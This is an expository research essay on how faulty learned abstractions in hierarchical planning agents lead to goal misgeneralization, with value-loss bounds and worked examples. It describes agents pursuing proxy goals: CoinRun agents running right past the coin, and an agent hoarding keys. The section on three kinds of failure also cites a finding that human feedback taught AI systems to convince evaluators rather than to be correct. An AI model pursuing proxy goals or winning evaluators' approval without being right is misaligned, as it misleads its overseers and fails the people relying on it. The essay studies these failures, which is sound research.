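# How errors in learned abstractions give hierarchical planning agents the wrong goals

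## Hierarchical agents and the ways their goals go wrong

A hierarchical planning agent makes decisions at more than one level of detail. It first plans a few large steps, then works out the small movements that carry out each one. To plan the large steps, it uses an abstraction, a simplified picture of the world that leaves out most of the detail. Engineers used to write these abstractions by hand, but many agents now learn them from data, and a learned abstraction can be wrong in ways the agent's makers never notice. Such errors may cause the agent to do its job badly or to pursue the wrong goal competently.

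Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates abstraction with a hiker walking back to a tent. In full detail, every tilt of the head is a choice, and every passing cloud changes the situation. The abstract version reduces the forest to six places, and the only choices are moves between them. Planning over six places takes little computation, but Abel also notes that for some problems they leave out too much for any good plan to exist.

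### A delivery robot and its task

Suppose a warehouse robot must fetch a package and bring it to a depot. The floor has 120 cells: 80 in a storeroom, 10 in a single-file corridor and 30 in the depot. A door separates the storeroom from the corridor. The package can be in any storeroom cell, on the robot, or in the depot.

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In the robot's task, a state consists of the robot's cell, the package's place and the position of the door, which makes 120 × 82 × 2 = 19,680 combinations. The robot can move one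 cell, grip or release. It earns a reward of 1 for releasing the package in the depot and 0 for everything else.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. The value of a policy is the expected total reward from following it, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shorter route has the higher value, because a delivery on the 40th action is worth $0.99^{39}$, about 0.68, and a delivery on the 60th is worth about 0.55.

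A state abstraction $\phi$ maps each detailed ("ground") state to a coarser one. Suppose the abstraction keeps only which room the robot is in and whether the package is in the storeroom, on board or in the depot. That leaves nine abstract states, none of which includes any information about the door.

To plan over those nine states the robot needs a smaller decision problem, the abstract MDP. Abel builds it by averaging. Each ground state $i$ gets a weight $w_i$, and the weights inside one abstract state sum to 1. To find the chance that action $a$ leads from abstract state $x$ to abstract state $y$, one takes every ground state inside $x$, works out its chance of landing anywhere inside $y$, and averages those chances by weight:

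$$P(x \to y \text{ under } a) = \sum_{i \in x} w_i \, \Pr(\text{next state lies in } y \text{ after } a \text{ in } i).$$

The abstract state "in the corridor, package on board" covers 20 ground states, one for each combination of ten cells and two door positions. If moves never slip, one move east reaches the depot only from the last cell, which covers 2 of the 20 states. If the abstract MDP weights the ground states equally, it gives a move east from the corridor a 1/10 probability of entering the depot. On the real floor, the move always succeeds from the last cell and never from the other nine. A plan that is optimal in the abstract MDP can thus earn less true reward than the best policy. This shortfall is called the value loss, and theorems can bound it when the merged states are similar enough.

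Planning a route between rooms one move at a time is awkward, so hierarchical agents abstract their actions too. An option is a multi-step action with three parts: the states where it can start, the policy it follows, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, the option "carry the package to the depot" can start wherever the robot holds the package, steers the robot towards the depot, and stops on arrival. Many methods for finding options begin with a subgoal, which is an intermediate state or set of states that a higher level sets for a lower level to reach, such as "in the corridor, package on board".

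The agent's remaining two components are a world model and a planner. The world model is learned and predicts the results of actions, often in a latent space, which is a compressed numerical representation learned by a neural network. The planner is a search procedure that uses the world model to compare courses of action. An agent that combines learned parts with an explicit planner is called a hybrid agent. The planner is the easiest part to understand. Given a model, a goal and a list of options, it returns the sequence that scores best, even if the model is wrong.

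### One decision, from camera to wheels

*H-JEPA* (2026) describes a current agent of this kind, which plans from images. Its planner works towards a picture of the desired outcome. Encoder networks turn both the present view and the goal picture into latent states, once for each level of the hierarchy. The top level then searches for the sequence of large steps, or macro-actions, whose predicted final state lies closest to the goal:

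$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \left\| \hat{z}_{H} - g \right\|^2,$$

where $\hat{z}_H$ is the predicted latent state after $H$ macro-actions and $g$ is the encoded goal. The states that the top level predicts along the way become subgoals. The lower level searches for actions whose own predicted outcomes, once encoded into the upper level's space, match those subgoals. In closed-loop use it aims only at the next subgoal, carries out the first few actions, takes a new picture and plans again from the top.

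Now put the delivery robot in the storeroom with the package in its gripper, and follow one decision down.

1. The designers state the goal, as a reward, a picture or a sentence. Nothing here need involve learning, but people can state the wrong goal.
2. A learned encoder turns the camera image into an estimate of the situation. It may mistake another box for the package. If the designers wrote the task in symbols, such as "package at depot", a labelling function also has to settle whether each symbol is true.
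3. A learned abstraction reduces the estimate to "in the storeroom, package on board". Whatever it drops, such as the door, is out of reach for every later step.
4. A learned world model predicts where each option leads, and the planner ranks the predicted outcomes by their distance from the goal or by a learned estimate of value.
5. The top level passes down the subgoal "in the corridor, package on board". With the door shut, no route leads there. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) has a name for a subgoal that the agent cannot execute: "a model-induced fiction".
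6. A learned option policy turns camera images into wheel commands, and a stopping rule ends the option, perhaps too early.

Every step after the first depends on learning. In *H-JEPA*, the goal picture passes through encoders just as the present view does. Suppose the top-level encoder gave almost the same latent state to a package in the depot and a package in the loading bay next door. The planner could then bring its distance to zero by delivering to the loading bay, and its calculation would show no mistake, because the planner's search uses a goal defined only in terms of the abstraction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues more generally that world models do not remove the risk in planning but move it into "representation, memory, and calibration".

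### Three kinds of failure

Most of these failures appear under distribution shift, when the situations an agent meets in use differ from those it met in training. Researchers distinguish three kinds of failure.

Goal misspecification means that the designers gave the agent a goal other than the one they intended. If the reward counts packages that leave the storeroom, a robot that drops them all in the corridor earns the full reward.

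Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward remains competent in new situations but pursues a different goal. Suppose the depot was always at the east end of the building during training. If the managers move it to the west end, the robot still navigates well, but it carries the next package east.

In a capability failure the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal. The managers polish the floor, and the robot spins its wheels.

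The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two goal failures in much the same way. Misspecification arises when the stated goal is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. In the experiment the report gives as an example, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Misgeneralization arises when a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data.

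*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a rough way to tell reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization, which is to check how the system scores on its training reward. A system with a misspecified reward scores well while behaving badly, whereas a system that misgeneralizes scores badly.

A low score, however, does not distinguish goal misgeneralization from incompetence, so Langosco and colleagues needed a test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. They took one from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). An observer describes a "device" by the rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an "agent" by the goal it optimises. A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain its parabolic path and a goal of reaching the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when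 cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as an agent even without any search, because its mechanical description is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

The comparison uses two probabilities for an observed path $\tau$: $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, averaged over many possible goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, averaged over many fixed reaction rules. Langosco and colleagues define a policy as undergoing goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its paths. The same calculation gives a guess at which other goal the policy appears to pursue.

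They tried the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Smaller numbers in the two middle columns mean a better explanation.

| Behaviour on the grid | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches a goal that stays in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders when it starts from a new position | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
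| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula classifies only the wandering path as a device. The researchers scripted all four kinds of path, so the results show that the formula can sort clear cases. They don't show whether it could sort the behaviour of a large trained network, and the researchers concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in complex environments.

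### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization comes from the same 2022 paper and uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. In every level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places.

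The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally carried on to the end of the level instead of going to the coin. Training had never given them a reason to distinguish "reach the coin" from "go right", and going right is presumably easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer. Even the original agents did not ignore the coin completely, since they missed it somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would.

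The training method learns an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and so guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates rose sharply at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor went through and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. One correct reward had produced two different wrong goals, "reach the wall" in the critic and "move right" in the actor. A hybrid agent whose planner used this critic to score plans would probably stop at the wall.

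The wall test also showed that the actor kept moving past the coin's original location. Bengio and colleagues write that the agent navigated to that location, a common summary of the experiment that fits the critic better than the actor.

Another experiment comes closer to hierarchical planning. In a maze with keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was tested with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than as a means to opening chests. A warehouse robot with the same fault would keep loading packages nobody had ordered.

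In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for regularities across 108 agents trained to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Most were trained on one goal object and then on another. Each agent was tested on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair. A model that gave each object a single score correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even over objects they had never encountered. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which proxy an agent follows seems to depend a good deal on the details of the network and the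 images.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues a proxy goal instead of the true one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the two goals require different behaviour, and let training accept any policy whose average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, lies within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can accept a policy that purely pursues the proxy. The paper also proves that, in the ideal case, training prevents this failure if it instead minimises the agent's worst expected regret over all distributions of levels, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. The main theorem assumes that the policy observes which level it is in. If it cannot, the bound on regret grows by the amount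 of regret that no fixed policy could avoid. An abstraction that merges levels where the goals conflict with levels where they agree would put an agent in that position.

### A wider definition, with a capability condition

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to any learning system. They call a model capable of a task if quick tuning, such as a new prompt or a little extra training, would make it perform the task well. In goal misgeneralization, a model has the capabilities the intended goal needs, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead of the intended one. The model need not represent a goal internally.

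One of their agents showed both kinds of failure. It had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and in training it often had a partner bot that knew the order. When paired with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization: it followed the bot faithfully and received far more penalties than a random policy would have. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which was a capability failure.

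A system can pursue the wrong goal without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked arithmetic examples, each with two unknowns whose values the computer asks for before it answers. Given "6 + 2", the model responded "What's 6?" They also repeated the CoinRun experiment with another training algorithm. Their original agents scored nearly the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they hit it mostly by accident. Varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make agents seek it anywhere.

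Their simplest example uses no deep learning and is close to a hybrid agent. An assistant learns a user's taste in flights from past choices and picks whichever flight scores highest. It scores flights on cost, number of stops, and whether they are at night. The user, Alice, dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. In the training examples she twice took a night flight because it was non-stop. The weights 1, −5 and 2 fit those choices equally well, and an assistant that learns them will look for expensive night flights.

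Shah and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralization, because resetting three numbers would fix it. The assistant could not be made to choose the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for daytime flights, and they classify that as a missing capability. The features are the assistant's abstraction, so the classification depends on whether that abstraction keeps the relevant distinction.

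### Where an error in the abstraction fits

The robot whose encoder merges the depot with the loading bay steers around every obstacle, then sets the package down in the loading bay instead of the depot. The reward is correct, so the robot scores low. Because its path looks purposeful, Langosco and colleagues' test would probably classify the failure as goal misgeneralization. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the classification depends on whether a little tuning could send the robot to the depot. If its abstract states don't distinguish the two places at all, tuning the goal will not help, and the failure is one of capability.

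The robot in the loading bay arguably has the right goal but an incorrect model of the world, so the usual formal account of goal misgeneralization does not describe it well. In a proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, the misgeneralizing agent's model of the world is correct in everything except the utility function.

Experiments show that bad intermediate goals can be worse than none. The agent in *SCOPE* (2025) plays text games using subgoals that a language model wrote once, in advance. When the researchers remapped a quarter of the item names so that the subgoals no longer matched the game, the success rate fell to 0.09, compared with 0.28 for the same design without subgoals. However, the success rate alone doesn't show whether the agent failed to reach its subgoals or reached subgoals that were wrong.

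*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers planners that set their own targets. It treats capability as competence at reaching a target, and goal generalization as the validity of the target itself. On that account, false beliefs about which targets are reachable involve both capability and goal generalization, because judging reachability requires understanding what the agent can do, and a planner that judges wrongly will favour bad targets. The distinction therefore does not determine in advance which kind of failure, if any, results when a hierarchical agent plans over a faulty abstraction.

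## What a planner loses when similar states are merged

The simplest error in an abstraction is merging two states that require different actions. One can calculate the resulting loss exactly in a small problem. Theorems give an upper bound on the loss in large problems, but this bound is often too high to be useful.

### Planning over averages

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Four states, numbered 1 to 4, form a ring, and in each the agent can move left, stay or move right. Every step that starts in state 1 or 3 earns a reward of 1, and steps that start in state 2 or 4 earn 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy stays put in states 1 and 3, which gives each a value of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. From states 2 and 4 it moves to a neighbour, which gives each a value of 9.

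Now suppose the agent can tell only whether its state's number is divisible by 3. State 3 keeps a label of its own, while states 1, 2 and 4 collapse into one abstract state, X. To plan, the agent needs a reward and transition probabilities for X. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, define both as weighted averages. The transition average is the one that gave the warehouse corridor its 1/10, and the reward average has the same form:

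$$R_A(x, a) = \sum_{i \in x} \omega_i \, R(i, a).$$

The weights $\omega_i$ are the same as for the transitions, and the definition leaves their choice open.

With equal weights, a step in X has an expected reward of 1/3, because one of its three states gives a reward. Moving right from X reaches state 3 with probability 1/3, because only state 2 has state 3 on its right. Staying in X forever is therefore worth 10/3, or about 3.3. Moving right until reaching state 3 is worth $V = \tfrac13 + 0.9\,(\tfrac13 \cdot 10 + \tfrac23 V)$, or about 8.3, so the planner chooses to move right.

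To act on this plan, the agent looks up the abstract state for its actual position and takes the planned action. This is the best choice from state 2. But from state 1, the agent gives up a reward it could have collected on every step, crosses state 2 and stays in state 3, for a value of 9.1 instead of 10. The average over the four starting states is also about 9.1, compared with 9.5 for the best policy.

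Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, point out that a learning agent cannot compute the abstract MDP because it doesn't know the weights. In practice, the agent estimates the reward in X by averaging over whichever of the three states it visited, so the weights depend on how it behaved. In the ring this makes little difference to the plan, because the planner prefers to leave under any weighting that isn't entirely on state 1.

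Averaging also discards useful history. An agent that has moved right twice without leaving X must be in state 2, so its next move right is certain to reach state 3. The abstract MDP still gives that outcome a probability of 1/3. Abel accepts this error in exchange for a small model that can still support good plans.

### When merging costs nothing

If the agent could tell instead whether its state's number is even, it would lose nothing. States 1 and 3 pay the same, and each action leads from either of them to the same abstract state. Li, Walsh and Littman set out exact conditions of this sort in 2006, in a common framework for state abstraction. Three of them matter here, from the strictest to the loosest:

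- **Same model.** For every action, merged states earn the same reward and have the same probability of reaching each abstract state.
- **Same optimal action values.** The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Merged states agree on it for every action.
- **Same best action.** Merged states need only agree on what to do.

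A good merge can eliminate many states. Abel gives the example of a wide, empty hallway with an exit at the far end. The agent's position across the hallway is irrelevant, so one abstract state per row is enough. Abel and colleagues use a similar grid, 10 cells high and 4 wide, with reward along the top. Merging the cells in each row reduces it from 40 states to 10 with no loss, and would still leave only 10 if the grid were a thousand cells wide.

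A planner can still choose badly when the merged states share the same best action. Abel lists the value loss for this condition as zero, but that loss is the gap between the best policy overall and the best policy that the abstract states can express, which a planner may fail to find. Suppose the delivery robot is at a fork where a short corridor and a cluttered one both lead east to the depot. Delivery is worth 0.9 through the short corridor, 0.1 through the cluttered one and 0.6 by a detour round the outside. In either corridor the best action is to keep driving east, so the condition permits merging them. With equal weights, the merged corridor is worth 0.5, so the planner sends the robot on the detour. If the short corridor carries most of the weight, both entrances look equally good and the robot may drive into the cluttered one.

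The best route, entering the short corridor and then driving east, was always expressible, but the averages hid it. Another condition on Abel's list, that merged states must also have the same optimal value, would forbid this merge.

Abel and colleagues relaxed the exact conditions for merging states for two practical reasons. Two states in a realistic problem are hardly ever identical, and checking optimal action values usually means solving the full problem, which abstraction is meant to avoid.

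### A ceiling on the loss for similar states

The relaxed condition allows a merge when the states' optimal action values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. Abel and colleagues prove that a plan which is optimal in the abstract MDP then has a value loss, from any starting state, of at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof has three steps, illustrated here with rewards between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. With these numbers, no policy has a value above 10.

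1. *The abstract action values are close to the true ones.* Imagine a process that follows the abstract MDP for $T$ steps and the real one afterwards. With $T = 1$, its action values are averages of true values that lie within $\varepsilon$ of one another, so they are off by at most $\varepsilon$. Each further abstract step adds a fresh error of at most $\varepsilon$ and discounts the existing error by $\gamma$. As $T$ grows without limit, the total approaches $\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, here 0.1.
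2. *A single choice is nearly optimal.* The abstract MDP may undervalue the best action by 0.1 and overvalue a worse one by 0.1. The planner can therefore prefer an action that is worse by up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, here 0.2.
3. *The agent may make that mistake at every step.* The discounted sum of these losses is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 2.

So the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same three steps give 1, 2 and 200. No policy can be worth more than 100 in this case, so an upper bound of 200 on the loss is uninformative.

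The ceiling on the loss is below the maximum possible value only if $\varepsilon < (1-\gamma)/2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this means action values on a scale from 0 to 100 must agree to within 0.005. In a task with a single reward at the end, like the robot's delivery, the planner can lose at most 1 in total, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.00005.

A designer who doesn't know the optimal action values can compare models instead. The states may merge if, for every action, their rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and so do their probabilities of reaching each abstract state. Abel and colleagues show that such states have similar optimal action values, then apply the earlier result, which gives

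$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,\bigl(1+\gamma(|S|-1)\bigr)}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of ground states. That number enters because the proof allows an error of $\varepsilon$ for every possible destination and charges each one at the highest possible value. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 states, the ceiling is 180 out of 10. For the warehouse, with its 19,680 states and $\gamma = 0.99$, merged states would have to match to within about 2.6 billionths before the formula fell below the maximum value of 100.

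The paper proves similar results for two other conditions, which compare the relative sizes of the action values in each state. These conditions can merge states whose action values differ in overall size but have similar proportions.

In the ring, the actual loss is far below the upper bound. Staying in state 1 is worth 10, while staying in state 2 for one step and then acting optimally is worth 8.1. Merging the two states therefore requires $\varepsilon = 1.9$. The first formula then gives a bound of 380, but the largest actual loss is 0.9.

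### Compression and loss in practice

Abel and colleagues measured the gap on five small problems, with $\gamma = 0.95$. At that discount the greatest possible value is 20 and the ceiling on the gap is $800\varepsilon$, so the ceiling is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.025. They solved each problem completely, then greedily grouped states whose optimal action values agreed to within $\varepsilon$, weighting the states in each group equally. The result depends on the order in which the program considers the states, so they shuffled the order and repeated the procedure 20 or 200 times.

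One problem was a ten-state chain, in which the agent can advance towards a large reward or go back to the start for a small one. As $\varepsilon$ rose, the number of abstract states fell and the plan remained optimal. On a 40-cell grid with five mines, the plan remained very nearly optimal. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, no two states had identical action values, so exact merging did not reduce the number of states. Looser merging did reduce it, but the plan's value gradually fell as well.

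Taxi, in which a driver must pick up passengers and take them to their destinations, is the problem most like the warehouse. For $\varepsilon$ between 0.02 and 0.025, merging reduced the number of states without reducing performance, while the formula allowed a loss of 16 to 20 out of 20. Beyond 0.025, performance dropped sharply. The researchers attribute this to the goal, since the driver earns no reward once a merge removes a fact needed to finish the job. In the random problem, many policies are nearly as good as the best, so losing the information for one of them hardly matters.

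The upper bounds are loose because they assume the worst error, in the worst direction, at every step. An error in an action value does no harm unless it changes which action ranks highest, and choosing the wrong one of two nearly tied actions loses little value. The experiments were easier than practice in one respect: every merge satisfied the condition, because the program checked it against the exact solution. A learned abstraction has no such check, and the Taxi result suggests that in a task with a goal, slightly exceeding the tolerable $\varepsilon$ can make the agent lose all the value.

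### Tighter measures of the loss

Work from 2026 removes some of the slack. One source of it is the factor $|S|$, which Zhang (2026), in *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning*, avoids by adding up the differences in transition probability over all destinations. Suppose that, for every state and action, the abstract reward is within $\varepsilon_r$ of the true one and this total difference is at most $\varepsilon_P$. The abstract model's prediction of any fixed policy's value is then wrong by at most

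$$\frac{\varepsilon_r + \gamma V_{\max}\,\varepsilon_P}{1-\gamma},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the greatest possible value. If both errors are 0.001 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the prediction is off by at most 0.1 out of 10, however many states there are. The condition is stricter than it looks, since a hundred differences of 0.001 can add up to 0.1. The formula also covers the error in predicting one policy's value, which is only part of what determines the value loss.

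Kandemir and Çelikok work with episodes of a fixed length $H$ and no discounting. Their "representation scale" is

$$\epsilon_{\text{rep}} = H\eta_R + \tfrac12 H^2 \eta_P,$$

where $\eta_R$ is the largest difference in reward between merged states and $\eta_P$ the largest total difference in their transitions. The square appears because one wrong transition affects every step that remains. With both differences at 0.001, the scale is 0.06 for a 10-step episode and 5.1 for a 100-step one. They state that this measure is tight up to a constant factor. No further ingenuity could therefore shrink it by more than a constant for all problems, because in some of them an agent really does lose about that much.

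Their analysis splits the loss in an episode into three parts:

- the gap between the best true value and the best value in the abstract MDP;
- the shortfall of the agent's policy within the abstract MDP;
- the gap between the value that the abstract MDP assigns to that policy and the value it really has.

More data can shrink only the shortfall within the abstract MDP. The representation scale bounds each of the two gaps, so even a perfect planner may lose up to twice that scale in every episode. In the worst case, any agent that acts through the abstraction provably incurs a loss of this kind.

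Agents use coarse abstractions despite this loss because having fewer states speeds up learning. In Kandemir and Çelikok's results for standard exploration methods, the leading term in the total reward lost to learning grows with the square root of the number of states that the agent distinguishes. Going from 19,680 warehouse states to nine would cut that term by a factor of about 47. But the abstraction loses reward in every episode, so over enough episodes this loss exceeds the reward saved by faster learning.

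Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, turns the same tension into a rule for when to refine an abstraction. The theorem behind it bounds the error in the agent's estimate of the optimal value:

$$\text{value error} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\bigl(\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}\bigr).$$

The learning error is the amount by which the agent's value estimates would still change after one more planning update over the abstract states. The abstraction error measures how much the merged states differ in reward and in where their actions lead. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the learning error is 0.05 and the abstraction error is 0.01, the estimate is within 0.6 of the true value. If practice cuts the learning error to 0.001, the bound falls to 0.11, but further practice cannot bring it below 0.1. Rosas's rule is to switch to a finer abstraction when the learning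 error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error.

The two errors need to be measured separately, because the learning error will fall to zero and stay there regardless of what the abstraction has left out.

Rosas tested the rule on small problems, using abstractions that merge actions as well as states. The table shows the effective number of state–action pairs left when the policy first becomes optimal, alongside the number that exact merging would keep.

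| Task | State–action pairs | Kept by exact merging of states | Kept by exact merging of states and actions | Kept by the adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms (navigation) | 1,664 | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door) | 1,165 | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Exact merging of states saves nothing in any of the three tasks. The adaptive method does better because it can ignore differences in value that never change the best action. It mostly merges states in Four Rooms, but in Taxi it mostly merges actions because picking up and dropping off matter in only a few places. Coarse abstractions again did the most harm in Taxi.

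### Abstractions made of readable concepts

Some designers want abstractions that people can inspect. Raman and colleagues study agents that represent each state only by yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the agent has the key. States with the same answers are effectively merged, so the ceiling of $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ applies, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference in action values between any two states that share their answers. Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection, picks a limited number of concepts from a larger bank to keep $\varepsilon$ small.

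When the concepts were always read correctly, policies built on the algorithm's choices outperformed three simpler selection methods in four of five environments. They beat the best alternative by 28% in a grid world with a locked door and by 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing. The algorithm did poorly in the video game Pong.

The algorithm needs action values, which in practice are estimates. If the estimates are off by up to $\delta$, the $\varepsilon$ of the chosen concepts can rise by $4\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an estimation error of 0.01 can add 8 to the ceiling on the planner's loss, on a scale of 10.

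The concepts also come from a trained network that sometimes predicts them incorrectly. Raman and colleagues prove that even a nearly perfect network can make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. Take the two states with the most different action values, and suppose the network's predictions for one are wrong in a way that matches its predictions for the other. A network with 99.9% average accuracy can still make this error, and one such state is enough because $\varepsilon$ is a maximum.

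Ordinary errors also reduce performance. On the pole-balancing task CartPole, with rewards scaled from 0 to 100, policies that used concept networks with 85% accuracy earned at most 43. Policies that used three concepts with 95% accuracy reached 77.

### What a bound on lost reward leaves out

All these results concern how much true reward the agent loses, not what it does instead. Suppose one delivery robot stalls in the storeroom, and another quickly drives its package to the loading bay and leaves it there. Both earn nothing, while the best policy earns about 0.68, so their value loss is the same. Yet stalling is a capability failure, and the trip to the loading bay looks like goal misgeneralization. An upper bound on value loss can rule out either behavior only if it is below 0.68, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ requires $\varepsilon$ under 0.000034.

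Even in the ring, a value loss of 0.9 doesn't show that the merge made the agent prefer state 3 to state 1. The reward function gives both states the same reward, and the planner made no calculation error, so the preference comes entirely from the merge. An observer who saw the agent leave state 1 and settle in state 3 would probably conclude that its goal was to reach state 3.

The guarantees also depend on $\varepsilon$ covering every state the agent meets. Abel and colleagues, Zhang and Kandemir and Çelikok all define their errors as the largest over all states and actions. A designer with a large problem can check only a sample, so Raman and colleagues run their selection algorithm on states from the agent's trial runs. Suppose an agent in the ring trains only from states 1 and 3, where it learns to stay. The divisible-by-3 abstraction merges no two states the agent has seen, so $\varepsilon$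 is zero on its training data. If the agent then starts in state 2, it applies what it learned in state 1, which has the same label. It stays in state 2 forever and earns nothing, while the best policy would earn 9. A guarantee that holds on the training data can therefore fail when conditions shift between training and use, which the next section discusses.

More experience doesn't necessarily reveal the fault. Kandemir and Çelikok consider agents that choose among candidate abstractions by testing how well each one predicts its own next label. *H-JEPA* and other joint-embedding predictive architectures also learn by predicting their own latent states. A coarse abstraction has an advantage in such a test because it has less to predict. For example, one that ignores the warehouse door doesn't have to predict whether the door is open. In the problem they construct, a candidate that merges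 two states with different best actions can score higher than the correct abstraction under every policy. The data the agent gathers while using that candidate never reveal the error, and the lost reward grows in proportion to the number of steps.

That proof concerns a choice from a fixed list of abstractions, so it doesn't directly cover a network trained from scratch. Kandemir and Çelikok also show that when the list includes a correct abstraction, an existing algorithm called GOLF avoids this problem. It scores all the candidates by how well they predict future reward, a target that no candidate can make easier by dropping distinctions. GOLF's average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

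## Abstractions that fit the training tasks and fail on new ones

An abstraction can leave out a fact that never varied during training without hurting training performance, and the agent has no sign that the fact will ever matter. A corridor with a single coin shows what happens when it does.

### A coin that always lay in the same place

The corridor's cells are numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent steps left or right, and reaching the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The full state consists of the agent's cell and the coin's cell. In training, the agent starts in any of cells 1 to 4, and the coin is always in cell 5. The learned abstraction keeps only the agent's cell.

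During training, the agent meets only one state in each cell, so this abstraction merges no training states and every reward and transition in the abstract MDP is correct. The plan "walk right to cell 5" is optimal from every start.

With the coin now in cell 1 and the agent in cell 3, the best policy takes two steps left and earns a discounted reward of 0.9 (with $\gamma = 0.9$). The agent instead walks right to cell 5, where its model predicts the episode will end, and earns 0. Because it takes the shortest route there, an observer would probably conclude that its goal was to reach cell 5. It behaves like the CoinRun agents, but here the planner makes no mistake and the abstraction alone causes the failure.

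A designer who could check every coin position would see the fault. Stepping left from cell 2 is worth 1 if the coin is in cell 1, but only $0.9^4$, about 0.66, if the coin is in cell 5, because the step leaves the agent four cells away from it. The abstraction merges these two states although their optimal action values differ by 0.34, the largest gap between any merged states in which the agent has yet to reach the coin. For the previous section's bound on value loss to guarantee anything here, the gap would have to be below 0.005.

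More varied training does not help much if the abstraction stays the same. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be in cell 1, 2, 4 or 5 and the agent starts in cell 3. A fixed plan over the agent's positions can cover only one side, so the agent finds the coin half the time. Its average return is 0.475, and the best possible average is 0.95. An agent that moved at random and turned back at the walls would average about 0.63.

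### Goals that the abstract states cannot express

The designers might try to correct the agent by rewriting its reward. But the planner can only use a reward that is a function of the abstract states, such as a number for each move between cells, and no such function expresses "get the coin".

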